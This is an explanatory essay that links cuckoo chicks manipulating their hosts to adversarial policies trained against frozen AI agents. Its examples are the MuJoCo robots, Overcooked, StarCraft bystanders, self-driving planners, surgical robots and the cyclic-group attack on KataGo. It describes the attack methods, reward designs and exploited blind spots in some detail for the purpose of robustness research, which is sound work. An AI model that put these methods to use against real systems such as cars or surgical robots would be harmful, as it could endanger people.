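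Evolutionary reasoning suggests that a cuckoo chick should get more food by sounding like several chicks than by sounding like one superb chick. A parent gains from feeding a chick only until more food no longer makes it likelier to survive. Parents should therefore have evolved to stop responding to a single chick's begging at around the level that the best and hungriest chick would need, and a cuckoo that exaggerated beyond that level would gain nothing. Four chicks can turn much more food into surviving offspring than one can, so parents should keep responding to a brood up to a higher level.

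A warbler's own chicks may not call as rapidly as a cuckoo chick because they would have to share the extra food. Being related to their parents and siblings should also restrain them, but only partly. Suppose a chick in a brood of four calls fast enough to bring in four extra meals. If the parents share the food equally, each chick gets one meal, and the caller falls behind its siblings because it alone spent energy on the calling. A lone cuckoo gets all four meals. Calling may also take less effort for the cuckoo, because it begs in a squat, whereas a blackbird chick has to stretch its neck to compete with its siblings. Nobody had settled the matter by the time of the 1998 experiments. Under either explanation, call rate can be a fairly honest guide to need among the warblers' own young because they don't benefit from exaggerating, but this doesn't protect parents from a chick that does.

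Davies (2011), in *Cuckoo adaptations*, distinguishes "trickery", which gets past a host's defences, as an egg that looks like the host's own does, from "tuning", which fits the cuckoo to the way its hosts incubate and feed once they have accepted it. Tuning might not provoke any counter-adaptation. The chick's begging call fits better under tuning when the hosts are reed warblers, which would feed the chick anyway. Matching the calls of the hosts' own chicks matters more where parents reject chicks that sound wrong, as some Australian hosts do.

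### A false mouth on the wing

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, the Japanese cuckoo with the yellow wing marks, has the same problem as the common cuckoo. Its chick also throws out the host's eggs and young, and Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, point out that hosts bring less food to a nest with one chick in it. The chick makes up the difference by raising and shaking a wing almost every time a host arrives with food. The wing marks are patches of bare skin, very close in colour to the inside of the chick's mouth.

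*Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (2005) describes host parents trying to place food on the patch instead of in the chick's mouth. This is the best evidence that they mistake the patch for a mouth and aren't just excited by its brightness. The display does increase feeding. When the Japanese researchers covered the patches with black paint, the chicks got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. The patches don't look much like open mouths to a person, but the nest is fairly dark.

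A patch of skin is enough to make hosts feed as if the nest held another chick, and the common cuckoo gets a similar result with sound. Honeyguides, African birds whose chicks kill their nestmates with hooked beaks, may have evolved the cuckoo's method independently. Davies cites a 1974 report that a honeyguide chick also sounds like several young. In each case, the chick has removed the brood whose signals would have kept the parents bringing food, so it has to replace those signals itself.

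### Calls that fit the host

Because chicks differ between host species, a begging call that works well on one host may work poorly on another. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, an uncommon host, and the swallows fed their young less often. A parasite that uses several hosts would therefore benefit from adjusting its call to suit each one.

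Common cuckoos form host races, lines of females that each specialise on one host species. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) recorded the chicks of four host species and of the cuckoo race that uses each. The hosts' notes differed in structure, but the cuckoos' notes did not differ to match. However, cuckoos in dunnock nests called faster than cuckoos in reed warbler nests, although they grew at the same rate, and dunnock chicks also call much faster than reed warbler chicks. The cuckoos seem to have kept one type of note and changed how often they gave it, and the warblers' feeding rule depends on that rate.

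This difference might be inherited or might develop in the nest. Inheritance is hard to explain because male cuckoos appear to mate with females of several races. Genes on the chromosome that only females carry could keep the races' eggs distinct, but sons don't inherit that chromosome, and they beg too. Cross-fostering, or moving an egg or chick to another species' nest, can distinguish the two possibilities. In 2006 Joah Madden and Davies reported moving young cuckoos to the nests of other hosts, including dunnocks. The chicks' calls changed with the host, so experience must play a part.

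*Nestlings of the common cuckoo do not mimic begging calls* (2020) compared cuckoos in the nests of reed warblers and great reed warblers that bred in the same area. The two hosts' chicks sounded markedly different, but the cuckoos sounded the same in both. Butchart and colleagues had found that cuckoos raised by great reed warblers called more slowly at first than those raised by reed warblers, but faster after eight days. A cuckoo's call changes so quickly as it grows that comparing chicks of slightly different ages could create or hide a difference. The evidence supports little more than the claim that common cuckoos use a general-purpose call and adjust its speed somewhat.

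The evidence for adjustment is much stronger in Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species. Its main host is the superb fairy-wren, whose chicks beg with a fairly pure note, but it also uses the buff-rumped thornbill, whose chicks make a long rasp. A cuckoo chick's call matches that of whichever host is raising it, even though the cuckoo evicts the host's young soon after hatching and so has no chick left to copy. In *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*, Langmore, Maurer and colleagues (2008) moved cuckoo eggs from fairy-wren nests to thornbill nests. All the chicks began with the fairy-wren call, but in thornbill nests their calls then became more variable and soon resembled the thornbill's.

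Langmore and colleagues concluded that the foster parents shape the call. The chick tries out variations, the parents give more food in response to some than to others, and the chick repeats what worked. It never needs to hear a thornbill chick. *Cuckoos*, a University of Cambridge web page from one of the collaborating groups, still describes how the chick does this without a model as a mystery, but experiments on other birds show that food alone can shape a call. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) describes budgerigars that gradually changed a call towards a target they had never heard, because researchers fed them for each closer attempt. They learned faster in a later experiment that played them the target.

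If this account is right, a young bronze-cuckoo learns by a process much like reinforcement learning, with food as the reward and its foster parents as the environment. Natural selection gave it the fairy-wren call and the ability to vary it, and within a few days the chick learns which variations get its particular foster parents to feed it. This is closer to how an adversarial policy develops than the usual account is, in which cuckoos and hosts adapt only over generations.

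A chick can learn which call to use in this way only if its hosts feed it more for some calls than for others. Scarlet robins, another secondary host, may not do so, which would explain why bronze-cuckoos in their nests never come to match the robin's call. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* offers the same explanation for a similar pattern. Young Levaillant's cuckoos clearly sounded like their main host, the brown babbler, but those with blackcap babblers mostly still sounded like the cuckoos with brown babblers. The chicks may also be unable to produce some hosts' calls, although one cuckoo with blackcap babblers did make a call that closely matched its hosts'.

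## How an adversarial policy is trained against a fixed agent

An attacker can learn by trial and error what makes a victim fail. If the victim's policy never changes, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. Gleave and colleagues developed this approach on simulated robots, and later researchers have applied it to settings with bystanders, cooperative games and traffic.

### Turning two players into one

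The method starts from a Markov game, a mathematical description of several agents acting in one world, in which the next state depends only on the present state and on what the agents do now. With two players it has four ingredients:

- S, the set of states, such as every possible arrangement of two robots in an arena
- A_α and A_ν, the actions open to the adversary (α) and the victim (ν)
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted
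- R_α and R_ν, the reward functions of the two players

An ordinary opponent is hard to plan against because it can adapt. A frozen victim can't. Its policy, π_ν, assigns fixed probabilities to its actions in every state, so the attacker can fold those probabilities into the rules of the game:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν)

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′)

with a_ν ~ π_ν(· | s)

Here s is the present state, s′ the next state, a_α the adversary's action and a_ν the victim's. The last line means that the victim samples its action from its policy in state s. The new functions on the left, T_α and R′_α, no longer take the victim's action as an input. The adversary therefore faces a Markov decision process, the one-agent problem that reinforcement learning was designed to solve.

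A penalty kick illustrates the reduction. Suppose a goalkeeper dives towards the side the kicker leans 80% of the time. Against a keeper who learns, leaning left and shooting right would soon stop working. Against a keeper whose habits are fixed, the kicker can treat the dive as a chance event with fixed odds, without knowing why the keeper dives that way. After the kicker leans left, a shot to the right scores 80% of the time and a shot to the left 20%.

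The adversary then looks for the policy π_α that gives the largest expected value of:

Σ γᵗ R_α(s⁽ᵗ⁾, a_α⁽ᵗ⁾, s⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gleave and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a win after 100 steps counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Even an attacker that knew the game's physics perfectly couldn't calculate its best policy directly, because T_α includes the victim's policy, which the attacker can't read. It has to learn by playing against the victim.

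### The training loop and what it requires

The adversary repeatedly plays against the frozen victim in the simulator. It receives a reward only at the end of each game, positive if it wins and negative if it loses or draws. After every 16,384 steps of play, a learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the adversary's network to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

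The attacker needs no access to the victim's weights or internal activity, but it must be able to play against the victim as often as needed. That is easy for anyone with a private copy of the victim. It would be much harder against a system available only in public, where millions of failed attempts might attract attention.

The victims came from a public collection of agents whose developers had trained them for 680 million to 1,360 million steps by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victims. Their task was also easier, because they had to beat only one fixed opponent, while the victims had learned to cope with many.

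### Winning without standing up

All the games took place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot received the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints, but no camera images.

In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner (the victim) tries to cross a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker from the public collection. The adversary never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground and did better than normal keepers against most kickers.

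An opponent's strange behavior alone wasn't enough to confuse these victims in You Shall Not Pass or sumo wrestling. Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force at its joints, and both won less than 1% of those games. They won 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, but a useless keeper still wins there whenever the kicker misses, so that game is much weaker evidence than the others.

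Sumo made the attack harder, because a wrestler that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. The first victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents did. (Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule. In the original game, a wrestler that fell before any contact got a draw, which would have made an attack without touching much less rewarding.)

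They then replaced the humanoids with four-legged "Ant" robots, and the adversaries won far less often. An adversary controls 24 numbers in the victim's input through the position of a humanoid body, but only 15 through an Ant's. The result fits studies of image classifiers, which had suggested that networks are easier to fool when an attacker controls more of the input. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so an Ant may stay upright even when the adversary disrupts its policy.

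### Sight as a handicap

To find out how a blocking robot lying on the ground could beat a runner, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner. They replaced the blocker's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical starting position. They changed nothing else about the runner's policy or the blockers.

| Blocker | Wins against the sighted runner | Wins against the masked runner |
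|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner could not see its opponent and, as expected, lost more often to the normal blocker. If the adversary had won by physically blocking the runner, masking should have made the runner lose to it more often too. But the masked runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary's advantage must have depended on what the runner observed.

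Seeing the blocker therefore raises the runner's win rate against the normal blocker from 22% to 53%, but lowers it against the adversary from 99% to 14%. If the runner faced a mixture of the two, seeing the blocker would still raise its overall win rate as long as the adversary made up less than about 27% of opponents. Checking for impostors involves the same trade-off, and the runner met no such adversaries in training.

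An ideal reasoner would not face this trade-off. Gleave and colleagues cite the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information cannot lower an idealised Bayesian agent's expected payoff. Such an agent could work out that the contortions of a robot on the ground are irrelevant, and run past. The trained network uses the blocker's position in the same calculation that controls its legs, and has not learned when to ignore that position.

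This result doesn't show that engineers should blind their agents, because the only adversary the masked runner faced had trained against the sighted one. A new adversary could train against the masked runner and would probably find a better strategy than lying down, since an ordinary blocker beats the masked runner 78% of the time.

The reversal also undermines the idea of ranking players by strength, since the sighted runner is clearly better against a normal blocker but clearly worse against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues therefore urge caution about training methods such as self-play, which rely on the assumption that a policy able to beat strong players will also beat weak ones.

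### Does the runner rely on a simple cue?

Perhaps the runner relies on one feature of the blocker, such as shoulder height, that usually indicates where a tackle is coming from, and the adversary fakes that feature. The masking test cannot distinguish this from a blind spot.

Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 numbers from inside the victim's network at each step of play against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. They then used the model to measure how probable the network's activity was against other opponents. The activity was least probable against the adversary, and only slightly more probable against the random opponent. Against other normal opponents it was mostly typical, although in humanoid sumo it was as unusual as against the random opponent.

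These results favour the blind-spot explanation. If the adversary merely imitated a familiar signal, it should produce fairly familiar activity in the victim's network, but it drove the network into states that ordinary play rarely reaches. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the random opponent produced activity almost as unusual and hardly ever won outside the shoot-out. The adversary seems to have found particular unfamiliar positions to which the network responds badly. Most unfamiliar positions are harmless, and a random opponent is very unlikely to find the harmful ones.

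Unusual activity doesn't rule out a cue either. A supernormal stimulus is also outside the range of what the animal has encountered, and it might well produce unusual activity in the animal's brain.

Gleave and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the runner uses features that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate, like the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. Their evidence is that a runner retrained against both the adversary and the normal blocker lost to the normal blocker in 57% of matches, up from just under half. The runner may have given up useful features to resist the attack, or it may just have lost some of its old skill while learning a new one, as networks often do. The suggestion is plausible, but a ten-point drop in one game is weak evidence.

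The runner relies on its opponent's position in a way that works against opponents that stand and fight, but there is no evidence that any single feature makes it fall. "Reliance on a simple cue" is therefore a poor description of its failure. A sharper experiment would mask one joint at a time, or copy the position of one of the adversary's limbs into the runner's view of a normal blocker. If one limb were enough to make the runner fall, the simple-cue explanation would be much more plausible.

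In the cooperative game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score. The easiest way for an adversary to make its partner fail is to refuse to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by requiring the adversary's policy to be the best response to at least one possible partner. The adversary trains only to score well with a helper, called a manipulator, while the manipulator learns to steer it towards strategies that clash with the victim's.

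The victim scored 240 when it played with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. Lauffer and colleagues found that the victim relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary went counterclockwise. The victim had learned this convention in self-play, where its partner followed it too.

### Attacks by bystanders

An attacker can be a neutral agent, which shares the victims' environment but is neither their opponent nor their partner. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained such agents in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They suggest as a possible motive that a company might want a rival's self-driving cars to crash.

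The problem still reduces to a single-agent one if every agent outside the attacking group keeps a fixed policy, because what happens next then depends only on the current state and the attacking group's actions. The reward is harder to define because the bystander isn't in a zero-sum game with the victims, cannot see their rewards and may observe only part of the scene. Peng and colleagues reward the bystander for damaging the victims and for delaying their task, both of which can make the victims fail. At the end of each game, the attacker learns whether the victims succeeded. A second network takes the bystander's observations in order as input and learns to divide that result into step-by-step rewards.

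They tested the method in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator:

| Victims' task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

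The step-by-step rewards made a large difference in some tasks. In the battle with eight marines on each side, they cut the victims' win rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for a traditional reward. In a harder battle, both rewards cut it by about 90 points.

These effects are very large, but they don't establish that the bystanders deceived the victims. A bystander car can also block the road, and the reward function explicitly rewards delay. The comparison is only between attack and no attack. Testing bystanders that moved at random, or victims that couldn't see them, would help to separate confusion from obstruction, as the controls in You Shall Not Pass did.

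### Better rewards and wider searches

A reward that arrives only at the end of a game gives an adversary little guidance. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, write more detailed reward functions. In each round, GPT-4o proposed four functions as code, the researchers briefly trained an attacker on each, and GPT-4o picked the best and used the results to write the next four. The process needed only four rounds. A second component looked for critical states, in which a bad move by the victim does the most harm, and gave the attacker extra reward for disturbing the victim in those states. In You Shall Not Pass, replacing some of the victim's moves with random ones raised its failure rate from 52% to 57% when the moments were chosen at random, and to 79% when they were critical.

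The full method had a higher success rate than the plain win-or-lose reward in all six tasks: 65% versus 37% in sumo, 85% versus 51% in You Shall Not Pass, 91% versus 68% in Kick and Defend, and 54% to 60% versus 27% to 33% in the three highway tasks.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Gleave and colleagues had reached 86% in You Shall Not Pass with the plain reward, taking the best of five training runs, so the 51% that Jiang and colleagues report for the same reward suggests a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues' attacker also sees the victim's observations. The reward that GPT-4o wrote for sumo encourages standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, as any good wrestler would. An attacker trained on it may win partly by being good at sumo, which would be weaker evidence of a flaw in the victim.

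Training also tends to find the same weakness again and again. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the games company Electronic Arts trained agents, playing as forwards, to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Twenty independent runs produced only two kinds of goal. The researchers then trained agents one after another, and gave each new agent no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot as an earlier agent's and from within two metres of it. A series of ten agents took 14 hours to train and found the original two kinds of goal and eight more.

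When Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that testers had already found in long manual sessions. People could carry out the same tricks because the agents used only the controls available to a human player and had limits on their reaction speed. The method doesn't require the goalkeeper to be a neural network, only to behave consistently, as hand-written rules also do.

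Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, searched for situations instead of opponents. Their target was TiZero, a football-playing system that had trained for 45 days. The search repeatedly shifted the starting positions of the players and the ball, and kept the arrangements in which some other policy did better than TiZero. For a starting arrangement θ, it estimated TiZero's regret as:

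regret = V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

Here π_T is TiZero and π_R is the other policy. V is the first-named side's average score against the second, starting from θ, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal. The other policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots supplied with the game. A positive number means that a usually weaker policy would have handled the situation better, so the situation can't have been hopeless.

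Samvelyan and colleagues found that TiZero was ineffective in some positions near the opponent's goal, misjudged the offside rule and sometimes scored own goals. To exploit these apparent blind spots, an opponent would still have to bring about the positions that expose them. The search could place players anywhere, so some of these positions may never come up in a real match.

### Traffic and robots in 2026

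Driving is the application that people worry about most, but it is poorly suited to this method because a driver determined to cause a crash can hit even a perfectly driven car. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly to avoid settings like this, where even the best policy may be exploitable.

The choice of reward therefore determines what a crash can tell us. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOcc*, trained simulated road users with PPO to run into a self-driving planner. An attacker gets a large reward for a collision, a penalty for leaving the area that the planner's sensors cover, and at every other step:

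λ(dₜ − dₜ₊₁) − κβ

The first term rewards closing the distance d to the planner's car. In the second, β is the fraction of the step during which safety braking holds the attacker back, and λ and κ weight the terms. Feng and colleagues tested six families of planners and found them vulnerable, but the attacker gets this reward for any collision, including those the planner could not have avoided.

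Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, took more care over blame. They rewarded a crash only if the attacking car had left the victim enough room to react when it changed lane or braked. For two cars in one lane, the minimum gap is:

gap = ½(v_l²/a_l − v_f²/a_f) + v_f·τ + 5 metres

The leading and following cars have speeds v_l and v_f and maximum decelerations a_l and a_f, which are both −5 metres per second squared. The reaction time τ is 0.2 seconds. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the attacker must leave 10 metres. If it pulls in at 20 metres per second in front of a victim travelling at 29, it must leave about 55 metres. A crash despite such a gap is good evidence of a fault in the victim.

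Humeniuk and colleagues attacked two learned drivers in a simple highway simulator. They first trained an adversary, then replayed its successful manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. They found roughly 200 distinct failures for each driver, which they grouped into about 12 patterns. In one typical failure, the attacking car cuts in at a legal distance and slows down, and the victim fails to brake in time. The victims were small networks trained for only 8,000 steps, so these counts are weak evidence about commercial systems.

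Learned drivers aren't necessarily the easiest to exploit, since a fixed rule is predictable whether a person wrote it or training produced it. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tested three drivers against adversarial traffic that had no access to their inner workings. A partly learned driver failed in 26% of cases, while a rule-based driver and one based on a physical model of car-following each failed in 51%. The partly learned driver did struggle to anticipate aggressive moves at high speed.

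Most work on physical robots has studied attackers that don't take part in the task. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports 620 physical trials on two surgical subtasks, in which altering what the robot saw cut the success rate of learned policies by 61% on average. The changes were disguised as natural variation in lighting, and the attacker needed the policy's weights. A bystander in the operating theatre would find it much harder to produce the same images.

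*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) is closer to the football search. One agent, Alice, builds scenes in which another agent's robot-control programs fail. That agent, Bob, then improves the programs. On 14 simulated tasks, the revised programs succeeded in 194 test scenes where Bob's originals failed, and failed in 39 where the originals succeeded. In one task, the robot had to put a container on a plate. The original program went for a distracting object instead of the container in every scene that only the revised program solved, which is a much simpler mistake than the runner's collapse.

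## How a weak player beats superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots that fell over in front of a collapsed opponent were never very good at running or wrestling, so better training might have removed the problem. Go is a harder test of that idea because Go programs have been far better than any person for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary, which loses to beginners, won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

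### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones (*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, 2026). A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four moves.

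An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. Players call such a group alive, and call a group dead if it cannot escape capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

A player may also pass, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which were written for computers and leave out this step. Each player scores a point for every stone they have on the board and every empty point that only their stones surround. A single enemy stone inside an area can therefore stop its empty points from counting, unless the surrounding group is so secure that its owner could pass every turn and still not lose it. White gets 6.5 extra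 points for moving second.

### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs an estimate of who will win and a probability for each possible next move. Without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked played about as well as a weak professional. The rest of its strength comes from search. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the program's creator explains that the search tries moves the network suggests, gets the network's estimate of each resulting position, and keeps extending the tree of possible games.

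At each of its own turns in that tree, KataGo follows the move c with the highest value of:

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here x is the current position, V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning after move c, and P(c) is the network's probability for that move. N counts the positions that the search has already examined from a given point onwards, and α sets how much the search explores. Some invented numbers, with α = 1 and N(x) = 101, show how this works:

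| Move | V | P | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.700 | 79 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.299 | 21 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.51 |

The search examines B next because it has visited B less than A, even though A has the better average. It doesn't try C until it has made more than 10,000 visits, so a smaller search will miss C even if it is the only move that saves the game. Search can correct the network's mistakes, but the network determines which moves it examines and how it evaluates the positions where it stops.

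Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating is more than 600 points above the best human player's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. KataGo reached this level through self-play. Its network learned to predict the moves its own search had chosen, which made the next round of search stronger. Training the network they attacked took nearly 57 million games and at least 15,881 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor.

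### Putting the victim inside the search

A program that searches usually assumes its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. This makes sense in self-play, but not for an adversary whose only purpose is to exploit its opponent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues changed the search to use the formula above on the adversary's turns and to draw the victim's moves from the victim's own network.

Suppose the adversary considers a crude trap that any decent player would refute at once. An ordinary search would find the refutation and reject the trap. But if the victim's network gives the refutation a probability of only 2%, the modified search calculates that the trap works 98% of the time. The attack on the robots required only games against the victim, but this one also requires running the victim's network on any position the attacker chooses.

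The faster version of this search takes the victim's simulated moves directly from its network, without running the victim's own search. A slower version runs that full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster version, with 600 visits per move, even when the real victim was searching thousands of positions.

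The adversary started from random weights, and its network needed only about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. It trained only on its own turns so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. A random player loses every game to a strong program, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time the adversary was winning more than half its games. The adversary used KataGo's training method, which also has the network predict which player will own each point at the end of the game, so it could learn even from games it lost.

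Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats easily, to be sure that it wasn't just better at Go. They also tracked how much compute they used, to rule out the trivial "attack" of training a copy of KataGo for longer. Timbers and colleagues had independently developed a similar search and used it against a private replica of AlphaZero, winning 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits. It is unclear whether the replica was superhuman at that setting.

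### The passing trick

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of V100 GPU time, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary played most of its stones in one corner and scattered others through the area that KataGo controlled. To a person, the scattered stones look clearly dead and KataGo seems to have won by a wide margin. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

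KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions were not inherently hard to judge.

Some Go players objected that KataGo had only done what a sensible person would do, and would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that it had trained on the rules it lost under at least as often as on any others. This answers the objection about the rules, but the trick is still narrow. It stopped working when KataGo searched as few as 32 positions per move, and KataGo without search generally handled passing poorly. An older version lost every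 game to an opponent that played random legal moves.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule by hand that forbade KataGo to pass while it had any useful move left. The first adversary lost every game against this version, which confirms that it had been winning because KataGo passed. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength in normal play, but it created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a player who isn't allowed to pass may have to move first. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and went on to win by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play and would lose by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

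### The ring of stones

Repeating the whole procedure against the patched KataGo produced a very different attack, which Wang and colleagues call the cyclic adversary. Training it took 2,223 days of V100 time, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Much of that time was spent running the victim's searches, and the adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, so the attack didn't depend on the patch.

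The adversary is a bad Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and by 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and finished at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It was still modelling its opponents as KataGo in these games, so it may have won a few less than it could have.

A Go expert on the team went through one game in detail. The adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

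- By move 9, the adversary's odd opening had already given KataGo an estimated winning chance of over 90%.
- At move 20, the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and let KataGo take the centre.
- From move 74 it used those "dead" stones to start an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo surrounded the small group with a chain of its own stones that joined up with itself in a ring, and the adversary gradually surrounded the ring.
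- Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing could save the ring.

The expert thought that somebody who had been playing for a few months might well have found the saving move. KataGo played another 109 moves with no chance of recovering.

In other games too, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses just one move before the ring is captured, occasionally after swinging wildly. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

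After about 220 million training steps, before it relied on rings, the adversary was trapping large groups that had few liberties, in positions cluttered with stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Rings became the adversary's main method at around 270 million steps. It did not beat a searching victim consistently until near 500 million steps, when it learned to make the decisive move far enough before the capture. It wins only on boards of 12 × 12 or larger, the sizes on which it builds rings.

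The method is simple enough for a person to use. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move without computer help. The adversary's method is therefore a general plan, not just a specific sequence of moves.

### How far search helps

If the network misjudges rings, a deep enough search should eventually reach the capture and discover the mistake. Giving KataGo more visits does reduce the adversary's success, but slowly:

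| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows differ by only five games, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain. But even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost most of its games.

These figures don't show whether search helps KataGo evaluate rings, because a victim that searches more might build fewer of them, and it also behaves less like the adversary's model of it. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten lost games, found KataGo's last chance to win in each, and had it search that position longer. At the original 1,600 visits, it had chosen the wrong move in all ten. It found a winning move in two at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. So search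 does help KataGo choose better moves, at least in games against an earlier and weaker adversary.

The finished adversary had adapted to victims that search by setting deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it in the earlier adversary's wins, and 8.4 moves in the finished adversary's wins against KataGo at ten million visits. If a search has to consider ten plausible moves at each turn, looking two moves further multiplies the work by 100. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

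The adversary lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but it could have won 5 of those, because it reached a winning position and then made a mistake. In all five, it found the right move when the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's search, although one position needed 100,000 simulated visits. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own doesn't help, which fits the idea that it wins through what it has learned about KataGo rather than by reading far ahead.

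### Why rings cause trouble

David Wu suggested an explanation soon after the attack appeared. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, though Wu had added some components that summarise the whole board. To judge a large group, such a network has to pass information along the stones step by step. In a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu compared the rule it probably learns to walking along a group in every direction, counting liberties and eyes until the group ends.

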